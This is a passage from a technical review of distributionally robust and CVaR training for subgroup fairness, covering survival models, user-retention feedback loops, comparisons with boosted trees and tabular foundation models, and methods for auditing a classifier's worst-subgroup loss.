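More recent evidence comes from survival models, which predict how long patients will live. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extended trimmed CVaR to losses that depend on several people at once, as the standard loss for survival models does. For ordinary classification losses, the method reduces to the one Zhai and colleagues proposed.

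The experiments used two medical datasets, METABRIC (breast cancer patients) and FLC (a general population sample), with four groups in each defined by clinical features. The settings were chosen without group labels, by minimising the tail loss on validation data. The C-index measures performance as the share of pairs of people whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for linear models, overall and for the worst group, averaged over ten runs.

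| Dataset | Standard model | Chi-squared DRO | Trimming plus CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC | 0.618 / 0.501 | 0.667 / 0.574 | 0.684 / 0.613 |
| FLC | 0.793 / 0.618 | 0.797 / 0.626 | 0.798 / 0.631 |

On METABRIC, the new method improved the worst group's predictions from guesswork to a useful level and narrowed the gap between that group and the overall figure from 0.117 to 0.071. It did similarly well with small neural networks. On FLC, the worst group's result improved by 0.013, about a third of the standard deviation between runs, and the predicted survival probabilities became less accurate.

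These results are more encouraging than those on CelebA because choosing the settings required no group labels. But the researchers had deliberately given false survival times to the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk under a fitted model, and trimming is designed to handle such contamination. The models were also too simple to memorise their training data, so the tail may have stayed more informative than it does for a large image network.

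The METABRIC results also show that the method with the lowest tail loss does not always predict best for the worst group. Kim and colleagues found that chi-squared DRO had a slightly lower loss than their own method on the hardest 5% of test cases (5.825 against 5.835), but its C-index for the worst group was 0.039 lower.

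## Simulated user loss and a test with human users

The benchmark experiments trained each classifier on a fixed set of cases, but when a service retrains on its users' data, the classifier affects who supplies the next training set. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this feedback with a mathematical model, a simulation and a test in which people used an autocomplete system. They trained with chi-squared DRO, so their results are only indirect evidence about CVaR.

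### How a group shrinks

In their model, a group that now has N users and a mean loss of R will have

N × ν(R) + b

users in the next round. Here ν(R) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new users. The developer then retrains on the data of the people who stayed and the newcomers. A group with a high loss makes up less of this data, so average-loss training gives it less weight. Its loss rises and more of its members leave.

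*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A service predicts one number for everyone. The correct number is 1 for group A, which has 70% of the users, and 0 for group B, which has 30%. The loss is the squared error, so minimising the average loss gives a prediction of 0.7, the mean. Group A's loss is then 0.09 and group B's is 0.49. In each round, A's share of users rises by a tenth of the difference in loss, which here is four percentage points.

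| Round | B's share of users | Prediction | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Minimising CVaR at any α up to 0.6 would instead give a prediction of 0.5 in the first round. Both groups would then have a loss of 0.25, and their shares would stay at 70% and 30%. CVaR works this well here because everyone in a group has the same loss, so the tail cannot fill up with hard cases from both groups.

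### When an equal split is unstable

If the two groups in this example were exactly equal in size, they would stay equal, but any small imbalance would grow. Hashimoto and colleagues worked out when this happens in their own model. Suppose k groups have equal numbers of users and equal losses, and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The equal split is unstable if

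S > k × (1 − ν) / |ν′|,

where ν is the share of users who stay and ν′ is the rate at which that share changes as the loss rises. S measures how strongly the groups' losses respond when the training data shifts towards one of them. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of GH⁻¹Gᵀ, where G contains the gradient of each group's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

In the paper's example, the correct values for two groups are −1 and 1, the loss is squared error, and ν(R) = e^(−R). Predicting 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. S is then 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable.

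With 1,000 new users per group in each round, the equal split has about 1,582 users in each group. Suppose chance changes this to 1,632 and 1,532. Retraining then moves the prediction from 0 to 0.03 in favour of the larger group. The larger group keeps 39.1% of its users and the smaller one keeps 34.5%. After the new users arrive, the groups have 1,639 and 1,529 users, so the difference has grown from 100 to 110. It keeps growing until the prediction fits only the larger group.

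If a single classifier could serve each group as well as a classifier trained for that group alone, S would be zero and the equal split would be stable. The feedback is therefore a danger only when improving accuracy for one group reduces it for another. If absolute error replaces squared error, average-loss training jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size, and no retention function can prevent this.

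### Limiting the loss in every round

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to retrain with chi-squared DRO in each round. The DRO loss is an upper bound on the mean loss of any group that makes up at least a chosen share s of users.

The objective has a variational formula similar to the one for CVaR:

the minimum over η of { η + C × √E[(ℓ − η)+²] }, with C = √(1 + (1/s − 1)²).

Hashimoto and colleagues state a larger C than their definition of distance requires, so their bound is looser but still valid. Squaring the excess gives extra weight to the highest losses.

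This bound is looser than CVaR's. For s = 0.2, the average squared distance of the weights from 1 can reach 16, which allows for any group that makes up at least one seventeenth (about 6%) of the population. If 10% of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5, but the chi-squared value is 1.

A bound for one round is not enough, because the group's share may fall below s before the next. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the share stays above s under several conditions. The group must start above s and supply more than a share s of the new users. No group may retain more than some maximum share of its users, ν_max, and the total number of users must not exceed what that rate could sustain. Finally, the group's loss must be low enough that the share of its members who stay is at least

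1 − (1 − ν_max) × (group's share of new users) / s.

For example, if s is 20%, the group supplies 30% of new users and ν_max is 90%, at least 85% of its members must stay.

If the DRO loss is low enough to ensure this, the group's own loss must be too. But training may not bring the DRO loss that low, and checking the condition requires knowing how users react to errors and who is joining. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice. The proof only requires the DRO loss to be an upper bound on the group's loss, so CVaR at α = s would work in its place. Because CVaR is never higher than the DRO loss, it would meet the condition at least as easily.

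### A simulated classifier

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method by simulating two groups of users whose cases are points in a plane. One straight boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone is 50% accurate on the other. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more per round, and users left in proportion to their group's error rate. They fitted a logistic regression in every round and repeated the simulation ten times.

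Average-loss training was accurate for both groups at first. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In the illustrated example, hardly any of the data came from that group after 500 rounds. With DRO set for groups making up at least 20% of the data, accuracy stayed at about 80%. In a separate test of unequal group sizes, DRO was still about 75% accurate on a minority that made up 1% of the data.

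New members kept joining the neglected group, so its share of the data shrank but the group did not disappear. Under these rules, a group's size settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, which is 2,000 users at 50% accuracy, 5,000 at 80% and 100,000 at 99%. Small differences between high accuracies therefore have a large effect on the next training set.

The simulation supports the theory, but its designers chose a task in which a good compromise between groups exists and average-loss training moves away from it. Many real tasks may have no such compromise.

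### Retyping tweets

For the test with people, Hashimoto and colleagues used 366,361 tweets in two varieties of English, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. An earlier study had estimated which demographic group the tweets came from. Hashimoto and colleagues trained language models that predict the next word from the previous one. They used five mixes of tweets, with 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% in African-American English, and trained one model with average loss and one with DRO on each mix, which gave ten autocomplete systems.

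Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the varieties, using a mouse and an on-screen keyboard that suggested words. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. A "yes" counted as staying with the service.

The paper reports 50 users for each combination of system and language variety, or 1,000 in total. Its appendix describes these as 1,000 tasks, so fewer than 1,000 people may have taken part. The researchers excluded responses that left the yes-or-no question blank, but do not report how many remained.

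The researchers estimated satisfaction and retention for every possible mix of tweets from the five they had tested, then put these estimates into their model of user loss. They simulated the loss because a full online experiment, with people using the service over several rounds, would have been too expensive. DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85% for African-American English. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English.

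The effect on user numbers builds up over time. If retention stayed at 70%, a group would settle at 3.3 times its number of new users per round. At 85%, it would be twice as large, at 6.7 times that number.

The uncertainty is considerable. The charts' error bars, which come from resampling the survey responses, cover only the middle half of the resampled results. A 95% interval would be about three times as wide. With 50 responses per combination, the 15-point difference between raw retention rates of 70% and 85% has a standard error of about eight points, so the difference is a little less than two standard errors. The fitted curves combine responses from several mixes, which should reduce the error somewhat. The paper doesn't report a significance test.

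The meaning of the satisfaction score is also unclear, because the appendix describes it in one place as happiness with the whole task and in another as satisfaction with the suggestions. The researchers also assigned workers to a language variety whether or not they spoke it. The results therefore show how useful the suggestions were for copying tweets in African-American English, and speakers of that variety might have judged them differently.

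Under DRO, satisfaction and retention were higher for the minority variety, which surprised the researchers. The workers' comments suggested they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Lower loss may explain only part of the improvement, since the training loss did not fully match what people wanted.

This is still rare evidence that worst-case training can improve a system in ways its users notice. But it comes from one autocomplete task, and none of the systems was trained with CVaR. Hashimoto and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss cases that DRO emphasises may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

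### Later simulations

Later simulations have given mixed results. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, simulated users who leave after errors. At the start, 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority used the service. Under one rule, one wrong prediction was probably enough to make a user leave, while under the other it took about three. The table shows the percentage of the minority still using the service at the end.

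| Data and departure rule | Average-loss training | Chi-squared DRO | Minimax over named groups | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one error | 32.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 92.0 |
| Census income, one error | 29.2 | 29.1 | 25.2 | 31.8 |
| Census income, three errors | 36.3 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 39.7 |
| COMPAS, one error | 27.1 | 18.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| COMPAS, three errors | 31.6 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 31.7 |

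DRO never kept more of the minority than average-loss training did. On COMPAS with the one-error rule, DRO had a much smaller gap between the groups' participation rates (15 points, compared with 52) because it kept only about 34% of the majority, while average-loss training kept 79%.

Chen and colleagues blame methods that optimise each round separately. Their method plans over many rounds using a model of how users respond, and it needs group labels. It made a large difference on the synthetic data but little difference on the real datasets. The simulations do not exactly repeat Hashimoto and colleagues' test, because the DRO distance depended on the share of each group's members who were active rather than on the group's share of the data.

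*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) reports a more favourable result in a simulation where people respond to the classifier by changing their features instead of leaving. After 30 rounds on synthetic data with a 20% minority and only slight changes to the features, the classifier trained on average loss was 89% accurate on the majority and 54% on the minority. The DRO classifier was 69% and 67% accurate. DRO nearly closed the gap, but the majority lost more accuracy than the minority gained, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%.

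Jin and colleagues tried a simpler objective, the mean loss plus a multiple of the mean squared loss, which also needs no group labels. In simulations with credit records, where users could both leave and change their features, this objective reduced the difference in loss between two age groups. It seemed to work better there than their two methods that used group labels.

### Why users leave and where they go

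Limiting a group's loss helps retain its members only if they leave because of that loss. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that users of speaker verification may leave because of errors, while loan applicants may leave because of rejections. They prove that if a fairness rule equalises something other than what makes users leave, a group's share of the data can keep falling until it is close to zero.

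CVaR has this weakness in lending. The flawless classifier in the earlier example approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose that only approved applicants return, and that each group gains 1,000 new applicants per round. Group A would settle at 2,500 applicants and group B at about 1,430, or 36% of the total, even though every applicant's loss is zero.

Leaving may also help users if they have somewhere better to go. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analysed several services that each retrain on their own users, and proved that each group uses a single service in every asymptotically stable outcome. In Jin and colleagues' example, one service could predict 1 and another 0, and everyone's loss would be zero without worst-case training. The danger is greater where people have no alternative.

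There appears to be no published field test of whether CVaR or chi-squared DRO keeps minority users in a deployed service. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the process a "sampling feedback loop" and lists only three works on it in the fairness literature.

A short trial could be misleading. According to *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024), comparisons made soon after a change give biased estimates of its long-run effect, because the mix of users is still adjusting. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, a group whose retention rises from 70% to 85% needs about 14 rounds to get 90% of the way to its new size.

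## Large comparisons against strong ordinary models

The benchmark experiments mostly compared a neural network trained for the worst-off with a similar network trained on average loss. On tabular data, such as credit files or census records, other models trained on average loss often outperform neural networks. A developer who wants to protect minorities needs to know whether CVaR training beats the best available average-loss model when both are carefully tuned.

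### Seventeen types of model

In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 model types on eight tabular datasets. A configuration is one choice of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers.

Four of the types were ensembles of decision trees, trained on average loss. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features and makes the same prediction for all cases with the same answers. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Gradient boosting, which XGBoost and LightGBM use, adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

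Seven types were neural networks with robust objectives: CVaR, chi-squared DRO, the trimmed versions of both (DORO), group DRO, Duchi and colleagues' covariate-level method, and average loss plus a penalty on the variance of the losses. The other six were logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network trained on average loss, and three fairness methods that use boosted trees.

Two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups. The datasets ranged from 1,000 German credit applications to 499,350 responses to the American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy, in percent, that any configuration reached. All columns except LightGBM show results for neural networks, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

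| Dataset | LightGBM | Average loss | CVaR | Trimmed CVaR | Chi-squared DRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 79.8 | 79.1 | 58.2 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 78.3 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 74.5 | 73.8 | 67.2 | – | 68.3 | 71.8 |
| Adult (census income) | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.2 | 81.0 | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| BRFSS (diabetes) | 87.0 | 85.4 | 85.7 | – | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Communities and Crime | 83.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 83.6 | 78.9 | 81.6 |
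| COMPAS | 71.8 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| German Credit | 84.2 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| LARC (student grades) | 73.9 | 72.1 | 49.2 | – | 61.0 | 70.2 |

LightGBM came first or tied for first in every row, and XGBoost was usually within a point of it. On ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and LARC, three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than chi-squared DRO and group DRO, overall and on the worst group.

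Gardner and colleagues also compared error disparity, measured as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. At a given overall accuracy, the trees' disparity was about as small as the robust networks' and sometimes smaller, particularly among the most accurate models.

### The exceptions

According to the paper's text, other methods beat the trees on worst-group accuracy in only two cases. Trimmed CVaR did so on Adult, and a fairness method that constrains training did so on Communities and Crime. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in both cases the model's overall accuracy was below the best its method achieved.

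The paper's tables give a slightly different list of exceptions. On Adult, the fairness method beats LightGBM (84.5% to 83.7%), while trimmed CVaR reaches only 81.0%. On Communities and Crime, trimmed CVaR only ties with the best trees. The text may have swapped the two datasets. The tables also show a third exception on COMPAS, where the variance penalty reaches 72.9% and LightGBM 71.8%. With only about 720 test cases for four groups, chance could easily produce a one-point difference.

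None of these exceptions favours plain CVaR. The fairness method that won on Adult also used boosted trees, so that result does not favour neural networks either.

### Separating the model from the objective

The comparison between trees and robust networks changes both the type of model and the training objective. Gardner and colleagues tried the robust losses only on neural networks, because the usual procedures for training trees cannot use them. The comparison therefore does not show whether a tree ensemble trained on CVaR would do better or worse than an ordinary one. The researchers say they have not shown that robust methods cannot match trees, only that the widely used configurations did not. They suspect that trees serve minorities well because they predict well in general, but they did not test this.

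Comparing the networks with each other avoids the problem. The search for the best CVaR network covered every setting of the average-loss network, combined with different values of α. Even so, worst-group accuracy was 6.6 to 22.9 points lower with CVaR on five datasets. On the other three, it was 0.3, 1.2 and 1.6 points higher. The two larger gains came from German Credit, which has about 100 test cases, and Communities and Crime, which has about 200.

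Part of plain CVaR's deficit may come from the software. On ACS Income, the best plain CVaR network was 67.7% accurate overall, far below logistic regression (81.5%), while trimmed CVaR reached 81.6%. The settings for trimmed CVaR included discarding only 0.1% of cases, which should make it almost identical to plain CVaR. Gardner and colleagues used different implementations for the two methods, so outliers need not be the cause of such a large gap. But trimmed CVaR also failed to beat the average-loss network on the three largest datasets for which the table has both results, ACS Income, Adult and COMPAS. The researchers could not run a full search of its settings on the first two.

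Duchi and colleagues' covariate-level method has results only for the three smallest datasets. Its best worst-group accuracy was 77.0% on Communities and Crime, 70.7% on COMPAS and 77.4% on German Credit. LightGBM scored higher on all three, and the average-loss network scored higher on the first two.

### Choosing a model by its CVaR

Gardner and colleagues checked how well different measures agree across model configurations. Accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 over all datasets and types of model, so a developer who picks the most accurate model will usually get one that also does well on its worst group. However, the correlation covers many poor configurations as well as good ones, and it may be weaker among the few best models.

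CVaR and accuracy were often only weakly related. Robust networks with the same CVaR varied widely in accuracy, although the tree ensemble with the lowest CVaR was typically also among the most accurate.

The researchers then selected the best configuration of each type twice, once by accuracy and once by CVaR. For chi-squared DRO and group DRO, selecting by CVaR led to significantly lower worst-group accuracy than selecting by accuracy. For XGBoost, the choice of criterion made little difference.

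This mismatch must come from the surrogate loss, since CVaR of zero-one loss never ranks a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one. Suppose that, on a binary task, one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 in every case and another gives it 0.49. The first network is always right and the second is always wrong, yet their CVaRs under cross-entropy are almost the same at every α, 0.67 and 0.71. A third network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 in 95% of cases and 0.05 in the rest is 95% accurate, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3.0, so selection by CVaR at that level would rank it last.

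Robust training tends to produce low-confidence predictions like those of the first two networks, which would explain why CVaR is more misleading when the candidates are robust networks than when they are trees. Without group labels, ordinary accuracy is a safer criterion than CVaR.

CVaR over groups can be useful for selecting models when labelled validation data are available. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) compared seven training methods on image datasets. When there were many groups, selecting models by their mean accuracy on the three worst groups gave fairer results on all but one dataset than selecting by accuracy on the single worst group. The three-group criterion amounts to group-level CVaR of the zero-one loss, with three groups in the tail, and is less noisy than the accuracy of one small group.

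### Cost and tuning

On ACS Income, the largest dataset, the full search of XGBoost settings took one CPU-day, while the search for chi-squared DRO took 58 GPU-days. At the cloud prices that Gardner and colleagues assumed, the searches cost about $74 and $10,000 respectively. The paper gives the number of XGBoost configurations as 12,000 in one place and 1,944 in another. Even if it was 1,944, each XGBoost model took less than a minute on average, compared with about 26 minutes for each DRO network.

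Much of this difference probably comes from using neural networks at all, since a DRO step on a small batch takes little more computation than an average-loss step. The robust objective does add another setting to tune, α, and trying seven values of it means training seven times as many networks.

Tree-based models also depended less on their settings. XGBoost's default settings gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on ACS Income, as high as after tuning. The defaults were less reliable on small datasets. On German Credit they gave 55%, compared with 81.8% after tuning, although both figures are rough because there were so few test cases.

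### Hospital patients

Medical records allow a test with larger groups and better-documented uncertainty. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used records from three hospital databases, with 212,140, 30,680 and 21,139 patients. For the largest, from Stanford, they predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For the other two, they predicted death in hospital from intensive-care data.

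They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. They compared a baseline model, trained on the average loss of all patients, with separate models for each group, balanced sampling of groups, model selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. Standard group DRO has the same objective as group-level CVaR with a tail no larger than the smallest group, but none of these methods minimises individual-level CVaR.

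The other methods rarely beat the baseline. In predicting deaths at Stanford, the baseline had an AUC of 0.827 overall, 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and between 0.73 and 0.89 across age groups. Group DRO improved on the baseline only for patients aged 75 to 90, whose calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) fell by 0.0037 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0057). When the groups were defined by age, group DRO often made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients by a similar amount. For readmission, no method improved on the baseline for any group.

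The study also shows why high loss can be a poor guide to which groups a model serves badly. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 45 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90. A model that simply predicted each group's death rate for all its patients would have a mean cross-entropy of 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one, because rarer events leave less uncertainty. The trained model's losses also mostly followed the groups' death rates. Patients aged 18 to 30 had the same low AUC as the oldest group, 0.73, but few of them died. A method that targets high loss would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients and neglect the youngest.

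Pfohl and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the part of each group's loss that was due to its death rate. This worsened results for younger patients less than the other versions of group DRO did, but it did not beat the baseline.

The comparison was not quite equal, because the DRO models used the network settings that had worked best for average loss. The researchers mainly tested flexible models on large datasets, and they note that robust training might help more with simpler models or very small groups. To improve predictions for a particular group, they recommend collecting more data on its members or recording features that make their outcomes easier to predict.

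### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees now have a strong competitor in tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table of labelled cases, such a model predicts the labels of further cases without training on that table.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compared such models with trees and robust networks. It is separate from the study of survival models. It used five datasets, on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides, and also predicted income within three US states. The table shows mean accuracy over groups, weighting every group equally, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

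| Method | Five datasets | Income, three states |
|---|---|---|
| Network, average loss | 72.1 / 44.7 | 77.9 / 63.7 |
| Network, CVaR | 69.1 / 45.6 | 76.1 / 66.4 |
| Network, chi-squared DRO | 70.0 / 47.8 | 75.9 / 65.0 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 / 46.0 | 79.1 / 66.0 |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 73.8 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 66.8 |
| TabPFN-3, group DRO on estimated groups | 79.3 / 72.6 | 79.2 / 71.1 |
| Network, group DRO with true groups | 76.5 / 71.8 | 79.8 / 78.0 |

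CVaR did better for the worst group in Kim and colleagues' study than in Gardner and colleagues'. It raised worst-group accuracy over the average-loss network by about one point on the five datasets and by 2.6 points within the three states, but its results typically varied by more than three points between runs. When trained on one state and tested on another, CVaR was 1.7 points behind. Its mean accuracy over groups was lower in every comparison. Kim and colleagues took the CVaR and chi-squared results from a 2025 benchmark by Tong and colleagues and did not rerun those methods.

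TabPFN-3 did slightly better than XGBoost and CVaR on both measures, and four other foundation models did about as well. CVaR training therefore still does not beat the best ordinary model, though that model may no longer be a tree ensemble.

Kim and colleagues also changed the objective while keeping a strong model fixed, which Gardner and colleagues could not do. They adjusted about 0.016% of TabPFN-3's parameters with chi-squared DRO. On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with average loss, 47.2% at α = 0.6, and 37% to 38% at α = 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. On the census income data, it fell from 65.3% to between 59% and 63%. Their formula allows more extreme reweighting than CVaR at the same α, so CVaR itself might have done less harm. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute robust training's poor performance to weak networks. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data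 with TableShift* (2023) had suggested combining robust losses with better architectures, but Kim and colleagues found no benefit from this for losses that reweight individual cases.

Robust training over groups, by contrast, raised worst-group accuracy on the five datasets by almost 25 points over the original TabPFN-3. Kim and colleagues clustered the training cases within each label, using the model's internal representations of them, and applied group DRO to the clusters. They used no true group labels in training or model selection.

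The size of this gain depends on what counts as a group. Kim and colleagues define groups by combining each attribute with the true label, as the CelebA experiments did. XGBoost's worst-group accuracy on Adult is 52.6% by this definition, but 83.6% in Gardner and colleagues' study, where groups depend only on race and sex. This difference probably explains why group DRO beats trees so clearly in Kim and colleagues' study but not in the earlier one.

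Kim and colleagues do not report ordinary accuracy, which may well have fallen. About 85% of the online shopping sessions ended without a purchase, so a model that recognises more buyers can easily misclassify many non-buyers. Estimated groups can also be wrong. In Massachusetts, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, whereas group DRO with the true groups raised it to 79.3% for the same model. On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.4% when eight clusters per label were used instead of two.

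### Better ordinary models and smaller gaps

Other recent studies partly support the idea that improving the average-loss model is a good way to help the worst group. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on nine datasets for a standard average-loss model and a stronger one. The stronger model did better on seven of them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.7% on average across all nine, and from 41.7% to 75.6% on one dataset.

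Models that predict better do not always have smaller differences between groups. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) compared TabPFN with a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression on four datasets. When trained on data without selection bias, TabPFN had the smallest gap in error rates on heart disease data, 0.04 compared with 0.18 for logistic regression. On law-school data its gap was the largest of the four, 0.49 compared with 0.33 for the random forest, although their accuracy was almost the same.

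Reweighting can create a gap between groups where an ordinary model had almost none. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested six classifiers and measured how often each missed positive cases. Before reweighting, the groups already differed less under tree-based models. In one condition, reweighting changed a decision tree's gap from about 0.3 percentage points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points throughout, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.

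### Text classifiers

Worst-case training looks somewhat better on text. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) tested ways of aggregating models on CivilComments, while changing the mix of groups in the test data by increasing amounts. With no change, DRO was one point less accurate than average-loss training (77.5% against 78.5%), but under the largest change it was 2.8 points more accurate (69.9% against 67.1%). The paper's own method was more accurate than DRO in both cases, at 77.6% and 72.0%, and its worst-group accuracy was two points higher.

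These figures concern DRO, not CVaR specifically. No large study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare CVaR with average-loss training on fine-tuned language models. The main evidence on CVaR for text is still Zhai and colleagues' test with BERT, a 2018 model, in which plain CVaR did not improve worst-group accuracy.

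## Measuring the worst subgroup of a finished classifier

An auditor can calculate CVaR for any finished classifier, including a tree ensemble or foundation model trained on average loss, so the poor results of CVaR training are no argument against using CVaR as a measure. But the auditor still has few cases in the tail to work with and still has to decide which subgroups count.

### Estimating the worst expected loss

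In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate covariate-level CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of people's expected losses given chosen features. The auditor needs the classifier's losses on cases that the developer did not use for training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the features that may define subgroups. These can include features that the classifier ignores, such as race, and even the true label.
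2. Split the cases into two parts. On the first part, fit a second model that predicts each person's loss from the chosen features.
3. On the second part, calculate the CVaR of the predicted losses.
4. Find the people in the second part whose predicted losses put them in the tail, and correct the result by the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.
5. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the two results.

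Step 4 is the "debiasing" step. Suppose that at α = 0.1 the predicted losses in the tail average 0.50, but the same people's actual losses average 0.58. The correction is then 0.08 and the estimate is 0.58. Whenever the tail contains exactly a fraction α of the second part, the predictions cancel out and the estimate is the actual mean loss of the people the loss model picked out.

Choosing the worst subgroup and measuring its error on the same data would overstate that error. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 10% in every group, and an auditor compares 200 groups of 50 people. By chance, the worst-looking group will usually have an observed error rate of 22% or more. If the auditor then tests new people from that group, the expected error rate is 10%.

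Small errors in the loss model have little effect on the estimate, because the people wrongly included in the tail or left out of it mostly have expected losses near its edge. If the model misses a badly served subgroup entirely, the estimate will tend to be too low, so the audit can make a classifier look safer than it is.

Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a similar estimator in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020). Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that it is not properly debiased, because it treats the edge of the tail as a separate unknown without correcting for errors in it. This objection seems overstated, because the edge minimises the variational formula, so a small error in the edge has almost no effect on the result.

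### Reading the certificate

An auditor who cannot choose α can instead set the highest acceptable mean loss. The certificate of robustness, α*, is the smallest α at which covariate-level CVaR does not exceed this limit. Every subgroup that is defined by the features and makes up at least α* of the population then has an acceptable mean loss, so a smaller α* extends this guarantee to smaller subgroups.

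For the ten people in the earlier example, whose features divide them into four cells, the curve contains these points:

| α | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-level CVaR | 0.70 | 0.633 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

α* is 0.69 for a limit of 0.50, 0.4 for a limit of 0.60, and about 0.27 for a limit of 0.65, which the curve crosses between 0.2 and 0.3. Subgroups of every size pass if the limit is 0.70 or more, and even the whole population fails if it is below 0.39.

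Group B has a 30% share and a mean loss of 0.60. The certificate covers it when the limit is 0.65 but not when the limit is 0.60, even though B's mean loss is then still just acceptable. A group smaller than α* may have a low mean loss, but the certificate does not guarantee that this loss is within the limit.

Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate the certificate from the predicted losses alone, without the correction in step 4, so α* will be too small if the loss model underestimates the highest losses.

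### What the guarantees require

Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that, for large samples, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and they give a formula for confidence intervals. One condition is that the loss model's largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The number of features matters only through its effect on the loss model, unlike in Duchi and colleagues' guarantee for training.

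Their guarantees for finite samples depend on either the complexity of the loss model or its performance on new data. The second kind suits neural networks, whose complexity is too high to give a useful bound. It limits the error to 2/α times the sum of three terms:

- how much worse the fitted loss model predicts than the best model of its type;
- how far that best model is from the true expected loss;
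- a sampling term proportional to n^(−1/4).

An auditor can use the data to put an upper limit on the first term, but not on the second. The sampling term is also large, at about four times the highest possible loss with 10,000 cases split into two parts, 95% confidence and α = 0.1, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. In practice, an auditor would therefore have to rely on the large-sample confidence intervals.

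The certificate also has a guarantee, which weakens as the subgroups get smaller. Li, Namkoong and Xia suspect that no method can avoid this.

They also ran a simulation that reversed the usual relationship between features and labels for 5% of people. At α = 0.3 the true value was 0.647, and the estimates approached it as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000.

### Warfarin doses and satellite images

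The first case study was about predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors often find it by trial and error. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models on records of 4,788 patients, using every available feature to define subgroups. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. They took 5% as the smallest subgroup of interest because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up that share.

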